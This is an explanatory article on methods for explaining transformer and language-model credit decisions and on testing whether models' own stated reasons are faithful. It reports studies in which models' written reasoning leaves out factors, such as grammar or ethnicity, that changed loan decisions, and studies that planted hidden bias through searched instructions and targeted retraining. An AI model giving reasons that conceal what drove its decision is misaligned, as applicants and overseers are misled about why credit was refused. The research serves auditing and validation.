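$A_l$ holds the attention weights of layer $l$, averaged over its heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents the copy of each vector that a transformer carries forward unchanged. Rollout assumes an equal split between the two, which affects its attributions. For example, suppose a two-layer model reads a salary payment and then a missed payment. In the first layer, the second position gives 60% of its attention to the salary and 40% to itself, and in the second layer it gives 50% to each. Rollout attributes 47.5% to the salary and 52.5% to the missed payment. Using the attention weights alone would give 80% and 20%.

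Rollout uses neither the value vectors nor the network's output layer, so it is the same for "approve" and "deny". Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that such methods are not usually tied to a particular prediction. They excluded rollout from their comparison because earlier studies had found it inferior to methods that divide up the output itself.

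### Whether attention explains a prediction

The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions began with older text classifiers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance. They also found very different attention weights that left the prediction the same, which makes it hard to treat the original weights as the reason for that prediction.

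Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. In one of their four tests, they reused frozen attention weights in a diagnostic model. The artificial alternatives did poorly there, which suggests that the learned weights held useful information even if other weights could produce the same predictions. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should use attention to find out which inputs mattered when other methods exist for that purpose.

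Newer experiments on language models show mixed results for attention and no clear advantage for gradients. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested both on seven models and four English datasets. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest, and compared the result with keeping random tokens. In 18 of 56 combinations, the chosen tokens preserved the prediction worse than at least half of the random sets did. Most of these failures involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. The results also depended on how they removed the other tokens. When one Llama model judged whether one sentence follows from another, the tokens chosen by attention beat 86% of random sets if the other tokens were deleted, but only 43% if they were replaced with words from other examples.

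Huang and Chan compared methods on two models and five datasets. When they kept high-scoring words, attention and integrated gradients (explained below) beat random scores. When they hid high-scoring words, the advantage mostly disappeared. On one model, attention got 0.768, random scores 0.779 and integrated gradients 0.864. On the other, integrated gradients and random scores both got 0.499.

Attention can still help diagnose a model. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* asked ten models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X was false. In all ten, attention to the claim was higher when the model answered wrongly. A validator could look for similar patterns in refused applications, but a correlation across many questions does not identify the cause of one answer. None of these experiments used credit data, and together they give a lender no good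 basis for listing the inputs with the highest attention as reasons in an adverse action notice.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how quickly the score changes as an input changes slightly. On its own it can miss an important input. If the predicted risk rises by 12 points over an applicant's first two missed payments and then levels off, the gradient at three missed payments is zero. Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from a starting point $x'$ to the applicant's data $x$:

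$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For this applicant, the average slope from zero to three missed payments is 4 points per payment, so the attribution is the full 12 points. With several inputs, the attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.

Integrated gradients can agree with Shapley values. The invented applicant's four risk figures fit the function $10+8u+12m+10um$, where $u$ is 1 for high utilisation and $m$ is 1 for a missed payment. Along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the method gives utilisation $\int_0^1(8+10\alpha)\,d\alpha=13$ points and the missed payment 17, which match the Shapley values. But if the last term were $10um^2$, the four figures would stay the same and the attributions would become 11.3 and 18.7. The result depends on how the model behaves for fractional inputs, such as half a missed payment, that no applicant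 has. With text, the line runs between token vectors, and most points on it do not correspond to any word.

In practice, a program adds up gradients at a limited number of points. *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (Modarres, Louie and colleagues, 2018) cites a range of 20 to 300 points for an error within 5%. With 50 points and five reference applicants, the program needs 250 gradient calculations, each taking roughly as much computation as three ordinary runs. The total is equivalent to about 750 runs, only slightly fewer than the 860 in the previous section for an application with 21 fields. The method saves much more computation on an account history, because one calculation returns the gradients for thousands of events at once.

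Integrated gradients requires a score that changes smoothly, so a lender can apply it to log-odds from token probabilities but not to a written verdict. Boosted trees also fail this condition because their output is flat between thresholds. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) extends the method to models that include trees, which could help a lender that passes a transformer's output to a tree model.

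### From scorecard reason codes to a starting point

Integrated gradients has a close link to a standard way of choosing reasons from a scorecard. As *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) describes it, "points below maximum" takes the difference between the best possible value of each factor and the applicant's value, multiplies it by the factor's coefficient, and ranks the results. In a linear model the gradient is always the coefficient $w_i$, so

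$$IG_i=w_i(x_i-x'_i).$$

If $x'$ is the profile with the best possible values, this is the points-below-maximum calculation, apart from the sign convention. According to Davoodabadi and Shakeri, Boardman and colleagues showed that integrated gradients extends the traditional credit method to nonlinear models.

In the earlier linear example, inquiries ranked first when the applicant was compared with the average of all applicants. If the baseline is instead 0% utilisation and no inquiries, the same applicant gets 0.03 × 60 = 1.80 for utilisation and 0.2 × 4 = 0.80 for inquiries, so utilisation ranks first. Because the baseline can change the ranking, a lender that uses this familiar industry calculation still has to meet Regulation B's "substantially similar" condition.

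In a neural network, the best value for one factor may depend on the others. In the simulated lending model in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), people with short credit histories had lower risk at high utilisation, so the best length of history depended on utilisation. The simulation also compared two ways of choosing reference applicants from those who had passed. When the reference changed, the most common changes in the leading reason for refusal were between late payments and revolving credit, which affected 16% of refused applicants. The choice of reference mattered more than the error in the fitted model.

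Modarres and colleagues found similar sensitivity in a neural network trained on home-equity credit applications. Changing the starting point could affect an explanation as much as changing the applicant's profile. As starting points, they considered an average applicant, whose risk the network put at 59%, and someone with no credit history, whose risk it put at about 100%. Starting from no credit history would make little sense when explaining a refusal, because the attributions for a refused applicant with a 60% risk would have to add up to about −40 points, as though the application had mostly helped.

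Starting points near the cut-off avoid that problem and gave more consistent explanations in Modarres and colleagues' tests, especially when the starting points also resembled the applicant. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* likewise gives more weight to real cases with near-neutral predictions, since the average input may not produce a neutral prediction. Applicants just above the cut-off are a natural choice for a lender and match one of the two methods in the commentary. The choice is easier for bank forecasters, who can use the data from the previous forecast, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) does.

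Modarres and colleagues also checked integrated gradients against a logistic regression. Integrated gradients identified all seven of the regression's most important features, and LIME identified two. This is encouraging, but the regression was a different model, and agreement on which features matter overall does not show that the reasons given for an individual applicant were correct.

### Relevance propagation

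Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards, dividing the value at each neuron among the neurons that produced it:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_iw_{ij}}{z_j}R_j.$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$, $z_j$ is the total input to $j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance already assigned to $j$. If $j$ has a relevance of 2 and its inputs are +3 and −1, the neurons that supplied those inputs receive relevances of +3 and −1 respectively.

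The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. It equals the logit, the model's raw score for an answer before conversion to a probability, except for amounts that the network's constant terms absorb. Arras and colleagues apply LRP to the difference between the logits for the singular and plural forms of a verb. A lender could do the same with "deny" and "approve", because the difference between their logits is the log-odds of one answer against the other.

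Conservation is a weak guarantee, because giving every token an equal share of the logit would also conserve the total. LRP usually treats attention weights as constants, so for the previous section's average of a salary (−1) and a missed payment (+3), it gives −0.5 and +1.5. The Shapley values were −1.5 and +2.5. Both pairs add up to the score of +1, but neither gives the missed payment a value of 2, which is how much the score drops when it is removed.

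Treating attention as constant also means that an event gets no credit for redirecting attention to other events. A newer version, AttnLRP, assigns half the relevance to the attention weights and passes it back to the vectors that determined them. One step does not conserve the total, but Arras and colleagues report that AttnLRP outperformed the older version in its developers' tests. Checking that the shares add up exactly to the total is therefore useful for finding programming errors, but it is weak evidence that the shares are right.

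LRP also divides up a single applicant's logit rather than the difference between two applicants' scores, so a field can receive high relevance even if every approved applicant has the same value.

### Customer visits at Capital One

One of the clearest financial uses of these scores is in advertising. In *FinTRec*, Katariya, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a Capital One transformer that predicts which products and offers a customer will respond to. For each customer visit, they averaged two scores: the mean attention over heads and layers, and Grad-SAM, which combines attention with gradients.

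To check the scores, Katariya and colleagues trained new models on only the most important visits. A model trained on the top visit alone was 4% worse at ranking customers than the full model, and one trained on the top two was 2% worse. The researchers conclude that a model can predict almost as well from a few visits as from the whole history.

This test only partly validates the scores. Katariya and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen visits, which might do nearly as well if visits contain much the same information. The retrained models can also learn to use a visit that the original model ignored. Katariya and colleagues had not yet compared the scores with integrated gradients or SHAP-based methods, and they say that finer regulatory uses remain unexplored. A lender could not cite the test as evidence for the reasons it gives when refusing credit.

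Davoodabadi and Shakeri describe their credit model's attention as focusing on recent, abnormal or high-impact transactions. Part of that focus comes from the model's design, which subtracts $\lambda$ from the attention score for each step back in time. If $\lambda$ were 0.1, this penalty alone would divide the weight of a transaction 20 steps further back by about 7.4. A high weight on last month's payment may therefore show little more than that the payment was recent.

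### Changing the activations in a mortgage model

Attention, gradients and relevance all describe a run of the model without altering it. A researcher can instead change the model's activations, the vectors it computes between input and output, and see how the output changes. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) uses this approach to study race in mortgage decisions.

The main model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 48 layers. The prompt told it to act as a mortgage underwriter and supplied a name, credit score range, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and US county. The model could answer only A for approve or B for deny. In each of the 1,500 pairs of invented applications, the two applications differed only in the name, with one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans.

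The decisions showed almost no overall gap. The model approved 27.27% of applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Inside the network, however, the two groups differed. Tripathy and Buckmann calculated the average difference at each layer $l$,

$$\mu^l=\frac1N\sum_i\bigl(h^l_{i,B}-h^l_{i,W}\bigr),$$

where $h^l_{i,B}$ and $h^l_{i,W}$ are the activations at the last token for the two applications in pair $i$. The length of this vector grew from near 0 to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last. At the two layers they examined, it was only about 1% of the size of a typical activation.

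They then added a multiple of the vector to the activations, a technique called steering. Among 32 approved applicants with White-associated names, adding 40 times the vector in layers 18 to 24 turned almost every approval into a refusal. Steering in the opposite direction produced few approvals among refused applicants with Black-associated names. Vectors from the late layers had little effect when added to their own layers, but adding them to layer 24 at 10 times their size flipped all 32 approvals. This suggests that the late layers still contained information that could affect decisions, although their vectors were also much longer than the one from layer 24.

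The other two models behaved differently:

| Model | Where steering worked | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Middle layers | Mostly flipped approvals for White-associated names |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Later layers | Mostly flipped decisions for Black-associated names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No reliable effect | The model often stopped favouring either permitted answer |

As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann built vectors from pairs of names associated with the same race. These had much less effect on Gemma's decisions, which is evidence that the original vector captured more than differences between individual names. But these vectors were also shorter, which may explain part of their weaker effect. Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for individual features representing race, using a tool that breaks activations into simpler parts, and found none.

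The study also tested whether changes to the model or its instructions could bring out a bias. An automated search found instructions that lowered approvals for applicants with Black-associated names without explicitly asking for racial bias. The gaps ranged from about 2 to 28 percentage points across four runs. Retraining 5,888 of the model's 12 billion parameters to refuse these applicants also produced a bias. The retraining shows how easily someone could add a bias, but not that the original model relied on one.

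### What steering adds to an attribution

In this study, an input attribution for the name field would be close to zero on average, because swapping the name rarely changed the decision. That would be accurate for the prompt tested, but steering adds information about what the network could do under other conditions. If a small push along a race-related direction reverses decisions, a validator has a reason to retest the model whenever the lender changes the prompt or retrains it.

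Neither the internal difference nor the steering result shows that race affected a particular refusal. A simple invented model makes the distinction clear. Let $c$ be the strength of an application and let $r$ be 1 for a Black-associated name and 0 for a White-associated name. The model approves when

$$c-\max(0,\,r-5)>0.$$

Anyone could infer the applicant's likely race from $r$, but changing the name never changes a decision because $r$ never exceeds 5. Adding 40 to $r$ would turn an approval at $c=3$ into a refusal, while subtracting 40 would do nothing. Researchers would find a hidden representation of race and a large one-sided steering effect, even though race had not affected any real applicant. Gemma may not work this way, but steering at 40 times the natural difference cannot rule it out.

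To test a single decision with a change of realistic size, a validator would either rerun the application with only the name changed or replace the activations at one layer with those from the matching application. The second test can also locate where in the model the name has its effect. Tripathy and Buckmann's paired applications already provide the first. In 22 of the 1,500 pairs, the model approved one application and refused the other, favouring the White-associated name 12 times and the Black-associated name 10 times. These cases nearly cancel out in the averages, but in each of them the name changed the outcome. It is harder to say whether race was the reason, because swapping two names associated with the same race might also reverse some borderline decisions.

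## Asking the language model for its own reasons

Attribution and steering infer a model's reasons from the effects of changing an input or an activation. A lender can also ask a language model for a self-explanation, which is the reasons it generates in words for its own output. A self-explanation requires only a few more lines of generated text and no access to the model's internals, and it already reads like an adverse action notice. But the reasons it lists can sound plausible even when they aren't the ones that led to the decision.

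When a model writes its explanation partly determines what the explanation can show. Reasoning written before the answer, often called a chain of thought, can affect the decision because the model computes the answer from text that includes it. However, the model can also use the application directly, so the answer may not depend on the reasoning at all.

A rationale the model writes after its answer cannot have affected that answer. When it writes the rationale, the model is continuing a text that already contains the application and the word "refuse". The rationale may still be accurate, because later tokens can draw on the vectors the network computed for the application, but nothing guarantees this.

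A lender can also ask the language model how a field generally affects its prediction, for example whether a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment more or less likely. A correct answer describes the model's usual behaviour, so it can be wrong for a particular applicant whose other data reverse the effect.

### Comparing stated directions with SHAP

In their October 2025 study of LendingClub loans, AlMarri and colleagues collected both rationales for individual predictions and general statements about fields. The data cover about 396,000 loans from 2007 to 2016. The researchers removed five columns, including the borrower's address and job title, and kept 20% of the loans for testing. Without giving any example loans, they had Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B estimate each loan's probability of repayment and then write a short explanation. In a separate prompt, they gave only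 a field's name and asked whether the field would affect the application positively, negatively or not at all.

None of the three predicted as well as LightGBM. Given one repaid loan and one defaulted loan, LightGBM ranked the pair correctly 73% of the time, compared with 67% for Gemma, 65% for Llama and 61% for Qwen. Averaging Gemma's estimates with LightGBM's gave 70%, which was worse than LightGBM alone.

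The October paper reports no results for the explanations of individual loans and compares the models' general statements with SHAP values for only two fields, debt-to-income ratio and sub-grade. The answers from all three models gave debt-to-income ratio a negative effect on repayment. The SHAP values mostly agreed with those answers, but Gemma's suggested that high ratios raised its estimate of repayment. For sub-grade, the statements and SHAP values agreed in all three models.

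In December 2025, AlMarri and colleagues compared the two for every numerical field. They tested Gemma and Qwen again, along with Mistral-7B-v0.3 and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, and added two datasets to the loan data. In one, the models used 20 fields to predict which of 7,027 Polish companies would go bankrupt within a year. In the other, they used 15 fields to predict which of 23,001 licensed finance workers in Hong Kong would not renew their licences within a month.

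To find a field's measured direction, they calculated the correlation between its values and its SHAP values across 250 cases. They counted a correlation above 0.1 as positive, below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral. They then asked each model for the field's effect, once as a label only and once as a label with a brief explanation. Random guessing among the three labels would be right 33% of the time.

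| Model | Average agreement, label only | Average agreement, with explanation | Loan fields, label only | Loan fields, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 28.9% | 37.2% | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

When the models were asked for an explanation, agreement rose in seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, fell in four and stayed the same in one. AlMarri and colleagues call the improvement moderate but consistent, though it is consistent only in the averages. The prompt put the label before the explanation, so the models could not have used the explanation to improve the label. The gain must have come from the new wording or from chance. For Mistral on the loan data, the new wording changed at least four of the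 12 labels, which makes either set of labels a poor basis for a stated reason.

### Problems with the comparison

These results are weaker evidence against self-explanations than they first appear, because the December prompt asked what impact a field would have on "the classification task", not on the model's own estimates. A model could correctly answer that higher profits make bankruptcy less likely even if its own estimates moved the other way, and the test would count this as a mismatch. This could easily happen with models that predict badly. On the licence data, Llama and Qwen ranked only 44% and 43% of pairs correctly, below the 50% expected by chance.

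"Positive" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a field pushes the prediction toward the positive class or that it is good for the borrower. These meanings agree in the loan task, where the positive class was full repayment, but conflict in the bankruptcy task, where it was bankruptcy. The prompt explained this, but a model's "positive" label for a healthy profit ratio may still have referred to the benefit to the company, which would agree with a negative SHAP value. The two mismatches that AlMarri and colleagues illustrate fit this pattern. Qwen and Mistral each labelled their most important bankruptcy field positive, although its SHAP values fell as the field's value rose.

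AlMarri and colleagues suggest instead that words such as "cash" and "profit" in the field names shaped the answers, and they propose testing this by replacing the names with neutral codes. Their counts are compatible with both accounts. When asked for explanations, the four models together agreed with SHAP on 52% of loan fields, 40% of licence fields and 36% of bankruptcy fields.

SHAP is also an imperfect standard, because the estimated values contain sampling error and a correlation ignores how large they are. A field that barely affects the score can still have SHAP values that rise steadily with the field's value, and the test would mark the sensible answer "neutral" as wrong. In the October study, for instance, the average size of Qwen's attribution for open accounts was only 0.001. With 250 cases, a field with no real relationship to its SHAP values would also fall outside the neutral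 band about 11% of the time.

The 33% baseline assumes guesses spread evenly among the labels. If most fields had a negative measured direction, a model that always answered "negative" would score much higher, even though its answers didn't depend on how it used each field. AlMarri and colleagues recommend reporting a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for how often each label occurs.

These problems probably don't explain all the mismatches, since the models often gave the wrong direction even for their three most important fields. But the models had only 3 to 9 billion parameters, date from 2024, and were never asked about an individual applicant. It isn't clear whether anyone has repeated the test on newer models. The results are a good reason not to copy a small model's general statements into a notice, but they are weak evidence of the rationale a current model would give for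 one refusal.

### The disagreement with LightGBM

The two papers describe the overlap between the language models and LightGBM differently. The October paper finds a strong overlap in the most important loan fields, naming sub-grade, grade, annual income and interest rate, although its abstract says that the rankings "diverge notably". The December paper reports a low correlation between the full rankings. On the loan data, its average Kendall coefficient was 0.148, which means that a language model and LightGBM ranked about 57% of pairs of fields in the same order. They agreed on the direction of the effect for 60% of the loan fields.

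Both descriptions can be true, because models can share a list of important fields but rank them differently. The October paper gives importance figures for ten fields. Leaving out ties, Gemma and LightGBM ranked 21 pairs of these fields in the same order and 20 in the opposite order.

The models also differed in the direction of some effects. For example, a higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM but lowered it in all three language models. LightGBM's result looks odd, but sub-grade already carries most of the information about risk, so the interest rate may have had a different role once the model took sub-grade into account. These comparisons don't test whether a self-explanation is faithful, because a model can describe its own use of the interest rate correctly even if another model uses it in the opposite way.

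### Evidence that models can describe their own decisions

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used a cleaner test of general statements. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between options of one kind, such as condos, vacations or loans. Each character's choices depended on five attributes, with random weights from −100 to 100. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without showing the models the weights.

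They used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between reported and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from common sense, whereas in the AlMarri studies a model could score well using only the general knowledge that debt is risky.

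Training the models on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters that were not in those examples. This shows that training can improve language models' poor self-knowledge. However, a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only about 56% of the variation in the weights. The choices followed a simple weighted sum, so the test did not measure whether the models can report an interaction between two fields.

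In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models' explanations of individual decisions. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the seven datasets covered subjects such as heart disease, income and bank marketing. None of the datasets concerned loan defaults, but most consisted of tables of fields like those in a credit application.

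Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. The observers were five other language models. Each saw a case and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a real case that differed in one or two fields. The observers made this prediction both with and without the explanation. The measure is

$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}},$$

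where $A$ is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. The gain varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had also found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

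An explanation might help an observer only because it contains sensible background information. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The original explanations did 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points better, depending on the model family, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. But the other models' explanations provided about 90% of the gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on this information.

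The explanations could also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In the income data, this was more likely when education or occupation changed, but no more likely when sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the main problem was poor description of how the models used relevant fields, not concealed social bias. They also warn that an average gain may not be enough for uses that need a guarantee in every case. Adverse action notices are such a use, because each one has to be accurate for the applicant who receives it.

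### Loan decisions with an unmentioned cause

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences on models' decisions that the models' stated reasoning left out. They tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, and on hiring and university admissions. The models wrote their reasoning before approving or rejecting each application. The paper uses "bias" to mean any systematic effect of an attribute, fair or unfair.

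One program groups similar applications and has OpenAI's o3 read 30 of them and suggest attributes that might affect decisions. For each attribute, another model writes two versions of an application, one with more of the attribute and one with less. A check then removes attributes whose two versions also differ in other ways, which eliminated 42% of the candidates. The program gives both versions to the model under test and counts how often the decision flips in each direction.

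If $D^+$ is the number of pairs in which only the version with more of the attribute wins approval, and $D^-$ the number in which only the other version does, the effect across $n$ pairs is

$$\Delta=\frac{D^+-D^-}{n}.$$

The program reports an attribute when this imbalance is statistically significant, after correcting for the number of attributes tested, and the model cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs. Another language model judges whether the reasoning cites the attribute. It agreed with human annotators 84% of the time, and in most disagreements it marked an attribute as cited when they did not.

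In the loan task, five of the seven models approved women 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points more often than men without citing gender. Both Gemma 3 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured applications in good English by 2.1 to 4.8 points. The Gemma models also favoured a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from ethnic minorities 6.0 points more often and mentioned ethnicity in only 1.7% of the flipped decisions.

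The clearest example for a lender involves grammar. Li Wei, a fictional dental hygienist aged 52, earns $55,816, has a credit score of 584 and wants to borrow $3,064 for legal expenses. When the application was full of grammatical errors, Gemma 3 12B rejected it and gave the low credit score as the reason. When the English was flawless, the model approved the same loan and gave Li Wei's low debts and stable profession as reasons. Across 2,191 such pairs, good English raised the approval rate by 3.5 percentage points, and the model's reasoning included language in 1.0% of the decisions that flipped.

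This pair alone doesn't prove that the errors caused the refusal. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version only once, with random token choice, so some decisions would have flipped anyway. These chance flips go in both directions and roughly cancel in the 3.5-point figure, but they lower the mention rate, because a model has nothing to mention when the attribute made no difference.

In the study, 5% to 20% of pairs flipped. If 20% of the grammar pairs did, good English might account for only 3.5 of every 20 flips, or about 18%. A model that mentioned language every time it mattered would then have a mention rate of 18%, still below the 30% threshold. The observed rate was only 1.0%, so this objection doesn't overturn the grammar result. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for minority religions is less certain, with an effect of 3.7 points and a mention rate of 12.4%.

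Other checks support the method. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants, either openly or in secret. Their program detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly ignored all the open ones. When they repeated the loan test five times on Gemma 3 12B, the preference for good English appeared four times, and no preference reversed direction.

But an attribute left out of the reasoning may not have influenced the decision. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, changing the name rarely changed Gemma 3 12B's decision, so a rationale that left out race would usually have been accurate. In the other experiment, the same model's reasoning left out grammar even though grammar had influenced the decisions. A lender therefore has to test its own prompt to find out whether an omitted attribute matters.

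### Incomplete reasoning and unused reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning can leave out a cause of the model's answer and still be faithful. They studied a common test that adds a hint to a question, such as an answer attributed to a Stanford professor. If the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, the test counts its reasoning as unfaithful. On three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning failed this test.

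Zaman and Srivastava then applied other tests to the reasoning that had failed. When they replaced it with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, so the reasoning had mattered even though it didn't mention the hint. They also found that an unmentioned hint could change the reasoning, which then changed the answer. Similarly, the grammatical errors in Li Wei's case may have led Gemma to describe the credit score more harshly, and that description may have led to the refusal. The reasoning would then have contributed to the decision without mentioning the errors that influenced it.

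They also sampled the reasoning many times. With 16 attempts, the chance that Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once rose to nearly 90%. They take this as evidence that much of the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful. For other kinds of hint, such as an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, extra attempts made little difference. A model that mentions the professor only 13% of the time would reach 89% in 16 independent attempts, but a credit applicant gets only one notice. If the missing factor was a principal reason, Regulation B requires the lender to include it, whether the model's reasoning was unfaithful or merely incomplete.

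The measured rate of faithfulness also depends on the method used to judge the text. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which an influence had affected the answer. A search for key phrases rated 74.4% of the reasoning as faithful. Adding language-model judges raised this to 82.6%. The rate was 69.7% with a stricter judge, which required the influence to play a real part in the argument. For one model, two of the methods differed by 30.6 percentage points. A vendor's faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the vendor also describes how the reasoning was judged.

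Reasoning can also mention the right factors without affecting the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models on sentiment and arithmetic tasks. In most general-purpose models, this changed the answer less than 18% of the time. Repetition may explain some of this result. If two sentences mention a missed payment, removing either one may leave the answer the same even though the model relied on the information. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning depended more on individual sentences.

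A model that depends more on its reasoning doesn't necessarily mention more of the causes of its decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a similar model that had no reasoning training. The program discarded candidate attributes that the models cited, which removed almost the same share for each model on the loan task (97.0% and 97.2%). The two models also had the same number of unmentioned biases on that task.

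Random variation complicates all these tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that both answers and explanations vary between runs, so a single run is poor evidence of faithfulness. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-32B's inconsistency limited its possible gain to 78%, but its actual gain was only 36%, so most of the shortfall was not due to randomness. Asking for an explanation can also change how well a model predicts. A lender that wants written reasons should therefore use the same prompt when it makes the decision and when it tests the reasons, and should repeat the test several times.

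### Mention, influence and justification

A lender that reads a model's reasons has to find out whether the text names a factor, whether that factor changed the decision, and whether it is an acceptable ground for refusing credit. The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others:

| Factor | Did the model mention it? | Did it change the decision? | Is it an acceptable reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
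| Li Wei's credit score | Yes | Unknown, because it was the same in both versions | Yes |
| Grammatical errors in Li Wei's application | No | Probably, given the average effect | Doubtful |
| An applicant's heritage, which Grok 4.1 Fast called irrelevant | Yes | Only a test could tell | No |

Counting mentions can mislead. Grok mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, sometimes only to dismiss them. Arcuschin and colleagues count a dismissal as a mention, so their program can miss a factor that Grok called irrelevant but that still affected the decision, even though such a false denial would be worse for a lender than no mention.

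Testing whether a stated reason influenced the decision requires changing the application, and the right change depends on what the reason means. "Your credit score was too low" could mean that the score contributed to the refusal, that it was enough to cause a refusal alone, or that a higher score would have led to approval. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that tests based on different meanings can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of test must itself be justified, and that for an adverse action notice the justification can come partly from the notice's rules and purpose.

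Whether a reason is acceptable depends on law and lending policy, so it can't be determined by measuring the model. Grammatical errors might be a sign of carelessness, but they can also be a proxy for national origin, and ECOA prohibits discrimination on that basis. If the errors caused the refusal, the notice has to mention them to be accurate, but mentioning them does not make the decision lawful.

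Even a true and acceptable reason may not help the applicant get a different result, as the earlier card utilisation example showed. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a case in which a language model correctly told a family that its assets exceeded the limit for public housing, but didn't mention that the family owned a home, which was enough for a refusal by itself.

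## Testing whether an attribution is faithful and stable

An attribution can be stable without being faithful. A program that named card utilisation as the main reason for every refusal would give the same answer on every run, regardless of how the model made its decisions. A bank's validators therefore need several tests. Repeating the calculation is a sensible first test because it takes the least work, and an attribution that changes between runs is not worth testing further.

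### Repeating the calculation

Validators run the same method several times on the same model and applicant, then compare the leading reasons. Each run needs a new random seed, because reusing a seed reproduces the same figures however noisy the method is. If a language model writes its score as text, validators also have to clear any stored answers so that the test covers random variation in the model's answers as well as the method's sampling error.

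LIME's explanations can be very unstable. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) describes a boosted-tree credit model that correctly classed a customer as a good payer. With suitable settings, LIME gave consistent explanations, in which the main factors were the customer's credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid instalments in the past year. With a poor choice of two settings, one of which controls how quickly the weights fall with distance from the customer, each run gave a different explanation.

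Passing shows only that the calculation is precise. The fast tree algorithm always passes because it uses no sampling, even if the lender has chosen an unsuitable reference group.

A variant of the test changes the application slightly. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) compared seven methods on three datasets, including one of German loan applicants, using 50 slightly altered copies of each of 100 cases. It measured how much the explanation changed relative to the change in the model's input, internal representation or output. This comparison matters because some explanations should change. If a model raises its risk estimate sharply at 30% credit utilisation, applicants at 29% and 31% should get different reasons.

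The choice of stability measure also affects the result. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found that random forests (averages of many decision trees) were the most stable models on two measures, but the measures gave conflicting results for boosted trees. These studies used tabular data, so a lender using a language model can't assume their results carry over.

### Changing the reference group

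The next test recalculates the attributions with a second defensible reference group. For a US lender, the obvious pair is the two groups in the commentary on Regulation B, applicants just above the cut-off and all applicants. If the leading reasons stay the same, the notice does not depend on the lender's choice of reference group, which the applicant never sees.

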